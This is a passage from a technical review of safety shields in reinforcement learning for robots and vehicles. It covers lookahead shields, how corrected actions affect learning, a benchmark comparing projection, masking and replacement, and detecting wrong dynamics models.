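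Thumm and colleagues first tested the methods on two kinds of Safety Gym task, each at two difficulty levels, with ten training runs per task. Projection greatly reduced emergency interventions in all four tasks, but returns were slightly lower. Replacement worked less well because it often found no acceptable action among its random samples. The shield received the exact positions of all obstacles, while the agent had only simulated distance sensors. On a real robot, hidden obstacles would make the shield more restrictive.

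The result was better for a simulated robot arm working near a person. Both methods reduced interventions from 2.5 percent of steps to about 0.25 percent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. Neither added much computation on typical steps, although replacement sometimes took much longer when it failed to find an acceptable action. Thumm and colleagues also ran the trained agents on a real arm and report smoother movements and fewer interventions, but give no figures for this test.

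They compared their methods with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to keep the number of interventions below a limit. On the arm, this agent could not perform well with few interventions, even after extensive tuning. It had one advantage in Safety Gym, where it pressed far fewer wrong buttons, which the shield's safety rule did not cover.

### Planning the recovery with the reward in view

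Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the recoverability test from Bastani's model predictive shielding but change what happens when an action fails it. Instead of handing control to the fallback immediately, the shield searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n\,Q(s_n,a_n),$$

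where every planned state must be one from which the fallback could still bring the robot to safety. The robot executes the first action of the plan and then repeats the recoverability test. If the search fails, the robot uses the ordinary fallback.

The sum covers the reward over the next $n$ steps, and the agent's Q-function estimates the reward after that. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Both routes look equally good within the planning horizon, but a puddle beyond the horizon on one side would reduce the reward. The Q-function gives that side a lower value, so the robot takes the other.

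During training, the policy also learns from the actions the planner finds, and a better Q-function leads to better plans. Early in training, however, the Q-function can lead the planner to choose poor actions. In one plotted run, the robot got through the first of two gates and then spent a long time trying to get through the second.

### How much the horizon helps

Banerjee and colleagues define recovery regret to measure how much the shield's recovery actions reduce return on the task. In each state where the shield intervenes, they compare the best achievable return with the return from taking the recovery action and then acting optimally. Recovery regret is the average difference, counting states where the shield doesn't intervene as zero.

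They prove that planning makes this regret small. For a planned action $a$ in state $s$,

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a) \ \le\ 2B\gamma^n+\epsilon_m .$$

Here, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the true optimal values, $B$ is the largest error of the agent's Q-function in the states reachable in $n$ steps, and $\epsilon_m$ is the error from searching a limited number of plans. With unlimited search, $\epsilon_m$ disappears, and the bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

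However, $2B\gamma^n$ can shrink very slowly as the horizon grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, looking five steps ahead reduces it by only 5 percent, and halving it takes 69 steps. A more accurate Q-function would therefore help much more than a slightly longer horizon. The proof also seems to assume that the planner can follow the best route. If that route includes a state from which the fallback can't recover, the planner must reject it no matter how far ahead it looks.

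Longer plans also take more computation. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible action sequences and concentrates on the more promising ones. Banerjee and colleagues looked five steps ahead and explored about 1,000 states per search, which took 0.4 seconds on average. The computation needed to explore the search space grew roughly exponentially with the horizon. Their program was unoptimised and used one processor core, so a better implementation should be faster. A robot that has to react within a few milliseconds would still need the ordinary fallback ready.

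### Getting through rotating gates

Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on five tasks with static surroundings and eight with moving obstacles, with five training runs per task. In the hardest task, the goal lies inside two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. A robot that stops or retreats whenever it gets close to a wall may never get through.

Averaged over the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened 76 percent less often with planning than with the ordinary fallback (21.3 times per episode instead of 90.4). These averages come from the paper's table of results; its text gives 24.7 and 124.1 instead. The improvement varied a lot. In a task with obstacles moving in small circles, planning reduced interventions from 144.1 to 9.3 for a robot that can accelerate in any direction, but only from 144.9 to 105.2 for a robot with two driven wheels.

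Planning helped most at the rotating gates with thick walls. For the robot that can accelerate in any direction, the average return was 13.0 with planning and −0.9 with the ordinary fallback. Most robots with the ordinary fallback couldn't get past the first wall even at the end of training. As their policies learned to head more directly for the goal, the shield sometimes intervened more often. Planning made little difference where the ordinary fallback was already adequate. With a single gate, for example, the robot that can accelerate in any direction scored 11.6 with or without planning.

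In a separate test on the same thick-walled task, looking only one step ahead didn't work. Agents with horizons of five and nine steps eventually performed equally well, but the nine-step agent learned faster.

All these results come from simulations in which the planner had perfect information and a deterministic model. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions could limit real-world use. They expect that the method can be extended to random dynamics because researchers have already extended ordinary model predictive shielding this way.

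### Comparing the lookahead methods

| | Predictive Dyna-Q shield | Proactive projection | Dynamic model predictive shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for the new action | Estimated return with the shield active | Progress along the intended line | Reward over $n$ steps plus estimated later return |
| Setting | Finite states and actions | Continuous, with bounded disturbances | Continuous, with a known deterministic model |
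| Computation | 0.9 to 1.8 seconds per step in total | Little more than the shield alone | 0.4 seconds per planned step |
| Evidence | Two small grids | Four Safety Gym tasks, a simulated arm and a demonstration on a real arm | 13 simulated tasks |

All three methods keep a hard guarantee because the lookahead only suggests an action, and a separate safety check or fallback remains in place. The guarantee still relies on the same models as before. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that model predictive shields need a representation of the safe states, which planning does not provide.

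For a robot near people, proactive projection currently looks like the most practical of the three, since it allows for disturbances and takes little time. Dynamic model predictive shielding has stronger evidence for tasks where the robot must get around an obstacle, provided its model is accurate. Jin and colleagues question whether that method would remain feasible with long horizons and many state variables. Their own method has the same problem if the designer has to divide a continuous space into many small cells.

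One argument against making shields more complicated is that a policy can learn to perform well with a simple one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that an agent trained with a sufficiently permissive shield can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The fallback's quality then matters less because the agent learns to propose good safe actions itself. But this long-run result doesn't help an agent whose surroundings have just changed, and Banerjee and colleagues' robots were still stuck outside the gates after 200,000 training steps.

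### Reducing the corrections still to come

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with projection. Projection moves each action to the nearest safe one, which keeps the current correction small but can lead to states that require much larger corrections later. For example, a drone flying straight at an obstacle needs no correction until it gets close, when it needs a violent one.

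They train a neural network $W$ to estimate the total correction still to come from each state. If $\ell$ is the squared size of the current correction and $x'$ the next state, the filter looks at

$$\ell + W(x') - W(x).$$

A high value means that the action will lead to more total correction than the best course from $x$. The filter penalises such actions but always enforces the original barrier constraint, so a badly trained network can make the drone's path less efficient but not unsafe.

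In one simulated flight, the drone's first command was safe, so the ordinary filter did not change it. The learned filter made a small correction immediately. Over the whole flight, this reduced the total correction from 218.0 to 93.6 and increased the smallest distance to an obstacle from 6 to 22 centimetres. Across 100 new starting states, the average total correction fell from 200.5 to 101.3. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced the average to 83.8 but took 24.97 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.31 for the learned filter and 0.31 for the ordinary one.

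The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the simulation had no disturbances. The network also assumes a fixed controller, so its estimates would become outdated whenever a reinforcement learning agent changed its policy. Smaller corrections don't necessarily mean more reward, because the controller's own plan may be poor.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look ahead without a complete model of the environment. The agent chooses between whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction, and learns the probability that each will stay safe until it ends. On the larger of two simulated city maps, learning these probabilities during training reduced violations by 87 percent compared with an unshielded agent that chose between the same behaviours. Learning them beforehand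 brought violations close to zero. The shield makes unsafe behaviours less likely but doesn't give a hard guarantee.

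## How correction affects learning, and the benchmark

When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the shield executes a different one, and the next state and reward result from that action. The agent therefore learns about the machine and the shield together, and how well it learns depends partly on whether it records the action it proposed or the one the shield executed.

### The altered MDP

Krasowski and colleagues express this as a change to the MDP. Let $\pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)$ be the probability that the shield executes the safe action $\tilde a$ after rejecting a proposal in state $s$. A fallback controller usually gives probability 1 to a single action, while random replacement gives every safe action the same probability. The agent then learns in an environment with the transition function

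$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \sum_{\tilde a\in A_\varphi(s)} \pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,T(s,\tilde a,s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the reward function

$$r_\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \sum_{\tilde a\in A_\varphi(s)} \pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,r(s,\tilde a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Safe actions have the same effects as before, while each unsafe action has the average effect of its possible replacements. For continuous actions, the sums become integrals.

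In this example, the car on the slippery road is one cell from the wall at speed 1 and can only hold its speed or brake. The fallback controller brakes. The car slips with probability 0.1, earns 1 point for each cell it advances and loses 100 points in a crash.

| Proposed action | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | $(0,1)$ with probability 0.9, crash with probability 0.1; average reward −9.1 | $(1,0)$; reward 0 |
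| Brake | $(1,0)$; reward 0 | $(1,0)$; reward 0 |

With the shield, the agent brakes whether it proposes braking or holding its speed. It therefore never experiences the crash and gets no sign that holding the speed was a bad proposal.

With random replacement, the same proposed action can lead to different outcomes. At $(5,2)$ on the dry road, braking leads to $(4,1)$ and earns 1 point, while holding the speed leads to $(3,2)$ and earns 2. If the agent proposes to accelerate, it ends up in each of these states half the time and earns 1.5 points on average.

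An unsafe proposal can never be the agent's only best choice, as long as the agent could have picked the replacement itself. Its value in the altered MDP is an average over safe actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms:

$$Q_\varphi(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde a\in A_\varphi(s)} \pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,Q_\varphi(s,\tilde a) \ \le\ \max_{\tilde a\in A_\varphi(s)} Q_\varphi(s,\tilde a).$$

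The best policy in the altered MDP therefore earns exactly as much as the best policy that proposes only verified actions. But proposing an unsafe action can earn as much as proposing the best verified one, as in the table, and then the agent has no incentive to stop proposing it.

The argument does not hold if the fallback can take actions that the agent cannot. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, some agents chose from a short list of actions, while the fallback could use any value in a continuous range. If a value outside the list is better than everything on it, the agent gains by proposing an unsafe action.

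### When convergence guarantees survive

Q-learning provably converges to the best policy in a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield preserves such guarantees because the environment combined with the shield is also an MDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* credits Hunt and colleagues with the same point, that a learning algorithm needs no changes and keeps its guarantees if it treats the shield as part of the environment. These guarantees apply to the best policy for the shielded environment, so an overly cautious shield may prevent the agent from ever finding a better policy that is also safe.

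The argument requires that the shield's response depend only on what the agent observes. This condition fails for the water tank if the agent sees only the water level. At level 2, the shield lets a closed valve stay closed but blocks the agent from closing an open one, so the same proposed action at the same level can have different results. This problem goes away if the agent also observes the shield's internal state. The shield must also stay fixed. If the designer keeps updating the disturbance bounds during training, the altered MDP keeps changing, and the convergence theorem can apply only once the updates stop.

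Masking requires a small change to Q-learning. The update rule uses the highest estimate among the next state's actions, and Krasowski and colleagues restrict this maximum to safe actions. Suppose the next state is $(5,2)$ and every entry in the table starts at a high value of 10 to encourage exploration. A masked agent never accelerates there, so the entry for accelerating stays at 10. Without the restriction, the agent would keep overestimating the value of every action that leads to $(5,2)$.

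There is less theory for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from a Q-function. Krasowski and colleagues report that Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that Q-learning with projection needs no correction if it records the proposed action, but policy-gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Krasowski and colleagues consider it an open question whether this correction is necessary in practice or whether penalising unsafe proposals is enough.

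### Four ways to record a corrected step

After each step, the agent updates from a learning tuple, the record of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four versions for a corrected step. All of them contain the state the system actually reached, but they differ in the action and the reward:

- *naive*: the proposed action and the reward the environment returned;
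- *adaption penalty*: the same, with a penalty added to the reward because the proposal was unsafe;
- *safe action*: the executed action and the reward the environment returned;
- *both*: one adaption-penalty record and one safe-action record.

Suppose the car at $(5,2)$ on the dry road proposes to accelerate, the fallback brakes, and the designer has set a penalty of 3 points. The car moves to $(4,1)$ and earns 1 point. Each record then contains $(5,2)$ as the state, $(4,1)$ as the next state and the following entries:

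| Tuple | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accelerate | 1 |
| Adaption penalty | Accelerate | −2 |
| Safe action | Brake | 1 |
| Both | Accelerate, and separately brake | −2, and separately 1 |

A Q-learning agent trained on naive records learns that accelerating here is worth the same as braking. With the adaption penalty, it learns that accelerating is worth 3 points less. Safe-action records improve the estimate for braking but don't change the estimate for accelerating, so an agent that overrates accelerating will keep proposing it.

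For projection, the penalty can grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so the agent can tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one. With discrete masking, the naive and safe-action tuples are identical because the agent picks only safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues advise against using the safe-action tuple with continuous masking, because the mask transforms even proposals that were already safe.

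A penalty also changes what the agent optimises. With exact Q-values and no randomness, this is harmless if a safe action is available, because the agent can avoid the penalty. But if the best safe action is at the edge of the safe set, a policy that adds random noise to its actions will often leave the set and incur the penalty. The agent then gets more reward after penalties by aiming further inside the set, even though this is worse for the task.

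### Why the executed action misleads some algorithms

Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. Q-learning needs only a record of the state, the action taken and what followed. If the car braked, a record that it braked is correct whether the agent or the fallback controller chose to brake.

On-policy algorithms assume that the recorded actions come from the current policy. A basic policy-gradient method stores a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the score of an action that does better than average and lowers the score of one that does worse. On average, the change to each score is proportional to the action's frequency in the records multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward.

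Consider again the policy that brakes with probability 0.1, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.6 at $(5,2)$. Count only the immediate reward and let the fallback brake whenever the policy accelerates. The average reward is 1.3, which is 0.3 more than braking earns and 0.7 less than holding the speed earns. The average changes to the scores are:

| Tuple | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
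|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.03 | +0.21 | −0.18 |
| Safe action | −0.21 | +0.21 | 0 |

With the naive tuple, the low reward is attributed mostly to acceleration, which is right because proposals to accelerate triggered most of the braking. With the safe-action tuple, it is attributed entirely to braking. The policy rarely chose to brake, but braking is the recorded action in 70 percent of the records.

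Theory also supports the naive version. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* restates a result by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that the gradient estimate for a stochastic policy is unbiased if it combines the probability of the proposed action with the return from the executed one.

### The survey's benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three corrections on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to balance a 1-metre, 1-kilogram inverted pendulum. In the other, it had to keep a quadrotor (the drone from earlier) hovering at 1 metre despite random disturbances of up to 0.1 in its horizontal and vertical acceleration.

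They used five learning algorithms:

- DQN, or deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table and works with discrete actions;
- TD3 and SAC, two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions that learn a Q-function alongside a policy;
- PPO, an on-policy algorithm, in one version for discrete and one for continuous actions.

Each agent trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor, with ten random seeds per configuration. All shields for a task used the same control invariant set, so differences between them came from the correction and the learning tuple. The main comparison used random replacement, and the fallback controller was tested separately.

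No shielded agent violated the safety rule. In quadrotor tests after training, unshielded agents using continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates between 94 and 96 percent.

On the quadrotor, averaged over the five algorithms with the naive tuple, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and changed the agent's action much less often than projection. For both replacement and projection, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and agents trained with it outperformed the average of the unprotected agents. Shielded agents started with higher rewards than unprotected ones and converged about as fast or faster. One likely reason is that they had fewer actions to explore, though an unprotected agent may learn more about the dynamics from its unsafe actions.

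Differences were smaller on the pendulum. The next table gives average rewards for trained quadrotor agents, with intervention rates in brackets. The survey's formula produces rewards between 0 and 1, but its listed results are negative, presumably because the scale was shifted. In the table, values closer to zero are better.

| Correction and tuple | Continuous PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
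| No shield | −0.86 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Random replacement, naive | −0.39 (23%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, safe action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Fallback, naive | −0.27 (27%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) |
| Fallback, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.20 (5%) | −0.17 (4%) |
| Projection, naive | −0.31 (47%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
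| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Projection, safe action | −0.44 (68%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.19 (49%) |

Replacement's lead is much less clear here than in the overall averages. With the naive tuple and continuous PPO, projection did better than random replacement. Over the three algorithms in the table, projection averaged −0.25 and random replacement −0.24. The gap between them was widest for discrete PPO, where random replacement scored −0.13 and projection −0.34. Masking came last with continuous PPO, at −0.43 with the naive tuple, but first with TD3, at −0.16.

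The penalty's effect also depended on the algorithm. For continuous PPO, it improved random replacement but slightly worsened fallback replacement and projection. It helped discrete PPO more consistently, raising fallback replacement from −0.34 to −0.19 and projection from −0.34 to −0.24. Several of the smaller differences were within one standard deviation, which was about 0.1 for many of the PPO results.

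The evidence against using the safe-action tuple with PPO is stronger. With random replacement and discrete PPO, the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the intervention rate rose from 2 to 82 percent. The off-policy algorithms TD3 and SAC did about as well with the safe-action tuple as with the naive one, as expected from the theory.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude from their averages that using the safe-action tuple helps with projection and hurts with replacement. They suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the executed action itself. But with PPO, the safe-action tuple also lowered the reward under projection, from −0.31 to −0.44 in the continuous version and from −0.34 to −0.44 in the discrete one. The kind of algorithm therefore seems to matter more than the kind of correction, which fits their advice to use the safe-action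 tuple only with off-policy methods.

### What the benchmark leaves open

In both tasks, the agent must keep a system near a resting point, and the safe set surrounds that point, so an action that keeps the system safe usually helps with the task too. This may favour random replacement, because even a randomly chosen safe action is unlikely to do much harm. It may also favour the penalty, because an agent that stays well inside the safe set is already close to its goal. Neither advantage is assured in a task where the shortest route passes right beside an obstacle.

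For continuous actions, the benchmark also used only the restrictive box-shaped mask, so its results provide little evidence about the ray and generator masks that Stolz and colleagues developed later.

Other comparisons in the literature the survey covers are hard to interpret. Krasowski and colleagues report that Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that masking converged slightly faster than projection in adaptive cruise control. Wang (2022), however, found that a masked driving agent reached its goal less often than one with projection. But the masked agent had only three actions, while the other had a continuous range, and this difference may explain the result.

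### Action aliasing

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* offers an explanation for the trouble with projection. Different unsafe actions can have the same nearest safe action, so projection makes them lead to the same next state and reward. The paper calls this action aliasing.

In the earlier car example, acceleration can range from −1 to 1 but is safe only up to 0.5. Projection turns proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 all into 0.5. If the best acceleration is 0.2, an agent that proposes 1 should lower its proposal, but a slightly lower one has the same result, so the agent can't tell from the result which direction to adjust.

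When an action has several components, projection removes only part of the information about the proposed action. If the safe set has a flat face, moving an unsafe proposal parallel to the face changes the executed action, but moving it straight towards or away from the face does not. At a corner, where several faces meet, a wedge of proposals leads to the same action, so projection removes more information there.

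This matters most for actor-critic algorithms with a deterministic policy, such as TD3. The actor network outputs an action for each state, and the critic network estimates the return. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimate. In the car example, a perfect critic's estimate would be flat between 0.5 and 1, so the actor would have no slope to follow there.

### Shielding the environment or the policy

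A designer can attach a projection to an actor-critic algorithm in two ways. In safe environment reinforcement learning, the algorithm treats the shield as part of the unknown environment, and the critic evaluates the proposed actions. In safe policy reinforcement learning, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy, and the critic evaluates the executed actions. The algorithm then has to differentiate through the projection. If $u$ is the proposed action and $\Phi(x,u)$ the executed one in state $x$, the chain rule gives the slope

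$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial q}{\partial \Phi}\cdot\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial u},$$

where $q$ is the critic's estimate.

For the car, $\partial\Phi/\partial u$ is 1 for safe proposals and 0 for proposals above 0.5. The critic may correctly estimate that less acceleration would be better, but multiplying its slope by zero discards this information. When the shield is part of the environment, the slope is exactly zero only if the critic is perfect. An imperfect critic that smooths over the edge at 0.5 may still move the actor in the right direction. Aliasing should therefore harm learning more when the projection is inside the policy.

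*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that both arrangements have the same optimal value, so they differ only in how they learn. Some algorithms make the same updates in both. A2C, for example, is an on-policy method whose critic estimates the value of a state without using the action. It computes its updates from the observed rewards, the state values and the probability of the proposed action, which are all the same in both arrangements.

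There are three ways to restore the missing signal:

- With the shield in the environment, the designer can subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions.
- With the projection in the policy, the designer can add this squared distance to the loss that the actor minimises. This considers only the current step and can bring a proposal no further than the edge of the safe set.
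- With the projection in the policy, a separate critic can learn the total of all future penalties. This method is new in the paper and can move proposals into the interior of the safe set.

The researchers compared these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, an energy management system and a navigation task with obstacles, training each configuration seven times. The energy system had to keep a building near a set temperature while limiting electricity costs.

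With A2C, both arrangements gave the same results, which matches the proof. With TD3 and no remedy, putting the projection in the policy worked slightly better on the pendulum than putting it in the environment, but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some runs failed to converge. With remedies added, at least one of the two policy versions always matched or beat the penalised environment version. The penalty critic worked better on the balancing and energy tasks, and the extra loss worked better in navigation.

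This comparison is somewhat generous to the policy versions. The paper's main results show each remedy only at the best of four tested weights, and its conclusion is based on whichever of two policy versions did better on each task. Differentiating through the projection also required a lot of computation, and these versions took 3 to 12 times as long to train. Leaving the shield in the environment and adding a penalty looks like the sensible default, unless the extra performance is worth the longer training.

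The experiments also suggest that a penalty's effect depends on the task and the size of the penalty. With A2C, a penalty improved performance greatly on the pendulum and quadrotor and slightly on the energy task. It slightly worsened performance in navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles. With TD3 on the pendulum, too large a penalty significantly reduced the return.

A penalty that grows with distance may also work better than the constant one in the survey's benchmark. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed agents with a constant penalty or none. It adds that Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in experiments with real quadrotors.

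### Learning from a differentiable simulator

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from many samples how the reward would change if the action changed. A differentiable simulator can compute this directly by applying the chain rule to its own equations of motion. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines such a simulator with a shield. If the policy proposes $a$, the shield executes $\tilde a$, and the system moves to $s'$ and earns $r$, the gradient is

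$$\frac{dr}{da} = \left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \tilde a} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial s'}\cdot\frac{\partial s'}{\partial \tilde a}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde a}{\partial a}.$$

The terms in the brackets describe how the executed action affects the reward, both directly and through the next state. The last factor describes how the executed action changes with the proposed action. Every learning signal passes through the shield, so aliasing is at least as serious here as when the projection is part of the policy.

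The paper examines projection and the ray mask. In the car example, the ray mask turns a proposal of 1 into 0.5 and a proposal of 0.8 into 0.38. The last factor in the equation is therefore 0.6 rather than the 0 that projection gives, so the policy still receives a weakened signal to accelerate less. This is an advantage over projection, although the mask changes more actions.

The researchers modified both safeguards, for example by changing how gradients pass backwards through them. They report that on three simulated control tasks, agents trained with the safeguards performed at least as well as agents trained without them or with sampling-based algorithms, and needed no more experience. The method works only with continuous actions, convex safe sets and a differentiable simulator. Contacts between objects can make the simulator's gradients unreliable.

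### Does the survey's ranking still hold?

The finding that replacement performs best no longer holds in general. Stolz and colleagues' masks outperformed random replacement on two of their four tasks and roughly matched it on the other two. Projection can also do better than its average results in the survey if the penalty grows with the size of the correction. Replacement by a fallback controller, combined with a penalty, is still a good starting point because it is simple, needs only one safe action and came close to the best results in the benchmark.

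The advice about learning tuples has held up better. Recording the proposed action is theoretically correct for policy-gradient methods and worked much better with PPO in practice. Adding a penalty usually helps, but less reliably when the task requires operating near the edge of the safe set.

### Removing or adding the shield after training

Once an agent trained with a shield performs well, a designer may want to remove the shield to save computation. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only while the shield is between the agent and the environment. The proof doesn't cover the policy alone because it concerns the actions that the shield lets through.

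The policy may depend on the shield to do its task. A policy that always proposes to accelerate can still park the car at the wall, because the fallback brakes in time. From $(5,2)$ on the dry road, the shielded car reaches $(0,0)$ without a crash. Without the shield, the same policy takes the car to $(2,3)$ and then into the wall. If the agent was trained with the naive tuple and rewarded for parking close to the wall, training gave it little incentive to learn anything else.

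A penalty makes the policy less dependent on the shield but usually doesn't make the policy itself safe. In the quadrotor benchmark, the shield still changed 4 to 13 percent of actions for penalised replacement agents with continuous actions, and 26 to 49 percent for agents trained with penalised projection.

Discrete PPO with random replacement and a penalty looks more promising, since its intervention rate in 30 test episodes rounded to zero. Even if the shield never intervened in those episodes, the share of episodes that need it could still be almost one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. Such a test can be misleading, as it was for Bastani's cart-pole policy, which looked perfectly safe for 200 steps but failed in longer runs.

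Removing the shield is justified only if a designer proves that the policy's action passes the check in every state the policy can reach. The shield would then never intervene, so removing it would change nothing as long as the model is correct. Such a proof is practical for a small grid, where a program can check each state in turn. For a neural network with continuous states, it requires solving the difficult verification problem that shielding was meant to avoid.

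Adding a shield only after training keeps the system safe but can reduce its performance. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that training without one may produce a policy that relies on unsafe states or actions. When a shield later blocks them, the policy may perform badly or fail because it never learned a safe alternative.

Brorholt and colleagues tested this in their 2023 work on hybrid systems. A shield restricted some of their agents to safe actions from the start of training. Other agents trained without a shield, and one corrected their unsafe choices only after training. The agents that trained with the shield performed better. Because the groups differed in when the shield became active and in whether it acted before or after the agent's choice, the result doesn't show that masking is better than replacement. It does support using the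 shield during training, even in a simulator where a crash would do no damage.

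## When the model is wrong or unknown

The main objection to provably safe reinforcement learning is that its proof fails if the model, the safety rule or the sensor readings are wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers want learning systems partly because machines have to cope with situations nobody anticipated. A model written in advance is most likely to be wrong in those same situations.

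### A slip that the model does not allow

Suppose the car is five cells from the wall at speed 2, the shield uses the slip model, and the agent proposes to hold its speed. Under the model, the car will end up two or three cells from the wall. Stopping from speed 2 takes at most two cells, so the shield approves the action. But the road is icier than the designer assumed, and the car slides two extra cells, more than the one the model allows. It is now at $(1,2)$, outside the fallback's domain. Braking is still the best choice, but if the car slips by one more cell, which is possible under the model, it ends up at $(-1,1)$, in the wall.

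The shield calculated everything correctly. The safety proof failed at the step that assumes the real next state is in $F(s,a)$.

If the designer had included two-cell slips in the model, the car would have needed a distance of

$$d \ \ge\ \frac{v(v-1)}{2} + 2(v-1) \ =\ \frac{(v-1)(v+4)}{2}$$

to stop from a speed $v$ of at least 1. That is three cells at speed 2 and seven at speed 3, compared with two and five under the old model. The car could then hold speed 2 only if it was at least seven cells from the wall.

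A misread state can cause the same crash even if the model is right. If the car is four cells from the wall and its sensor reports five, the shield lets it hold its speed, and an ordinary one-cell slip takes it to $(1,2)$.

A gap in the safety rule is harder to find because the machine can behave exactly as predicted and still do something it shouldn't, as Thumm and colleagues' robots did when they pressed wrong buttons. Most remedies below improve the model of how the machine moves, and none adds a missing rule.

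### Fitting the model to recorded behaviour

A designer can test a model by comparing it with recordings of the real machine. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, run a robot through a series of test cases. For each test $m$, they record the commands, the starting state and the measured output $y_m(t)$. They then use the model to compute the reachable set $\mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)$ for the same commands and starting state. The model passes if

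$$y_m(t) \in \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t) \quad \text{for every test } m \text{ and every time } t \in [0,t^*],$$

where $t^*$ is the length of the tests. A single measurement outside the set is enough to fail the model.

The same condition can be used to choose the disturbance bounds. Liu and colleagues look for the model parameters that minimise

$$\sum_m \int_0^{t^*} \lVert \mathcal{R}^{(m)}(t)\rVert\,dt$$

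while keeping every measurement inside its reachable set. The norm measures a set by adding up the side lengths of the smallest box around it. The parameters include one set of disturbances to the motion and another of measurement errors. If the equations of motion are linear and already known, and the designer fixes the directions of the zonotopes' generators, only the centres and sizes remain to be found. The problem is then a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

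For the car, recordings with slips of at most one cell would produce the original slip model. One recorded slip of two cells would increase the bound and the car's safe distances at every speed above 1. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on robot arms that excluded outlying measurements. Doing this in a safety model would prevent a single measurement from making the shield much more cautious, but it could also remove an event that the shield must allow for.

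Liu and colleagues note that a strict conformance test for nonlinear systems also needs predicted sets that are slightly too small, whereas the shield uses sets that are slightly too large. In a conformance test, a set that is too large could contain a measurement that the model cannot produce, and the model would pass when it should fail.

They fitted six models to a real robot arm with six joints. The simplest described each joint only by its position and velocity. The most detailed also included the filter that estimates the velocity and a communication delay of 4 milliseconds in each direction. The most detailed model's reachable sets were 10 to 16 times smaller, depending on the joint, because much of what had looked like random disturbance was predictable with a better model. Improving the model can therefore give the agent far more freedom without weakening the guarantee.

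Passing the test shows only that the model covers the recordings. Three million recorded steps without a two-cell slip would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a slip rate of about one in a million. This estimate assumes that the recorded steps are typical of later use, but a new controller may take the machine into untested states.

Liu and colleagues found that when they designed controllers using fitted models that were too simple, the program often chose a controller that would have made the real robot unstable. One reason was that the tests had not triggered the relevant behaviour. They therefore propose fitting the models, designing a controller, running the robot with it and adding the new recordings to the data, then repeating these steps until the new recordings fit the existing model. But they warn that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot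 and its operator, so this behaviour is hard to record.

### Detecting a wrong model during operation

A model monitor continues the comparison while the machine is running. It checks what happened after an action, whereas the controller monitor from the theorem-proving method checks the action before the machine executes it. Fulton and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive the model monitor from the model. The monitor takes the old state, the action and the new state, and returns true only if the change is possible under the model. When the car holds its speed at $(5,2)$ and ends up at $(1,2)$, the monitor for the one-cell slip model returns false.

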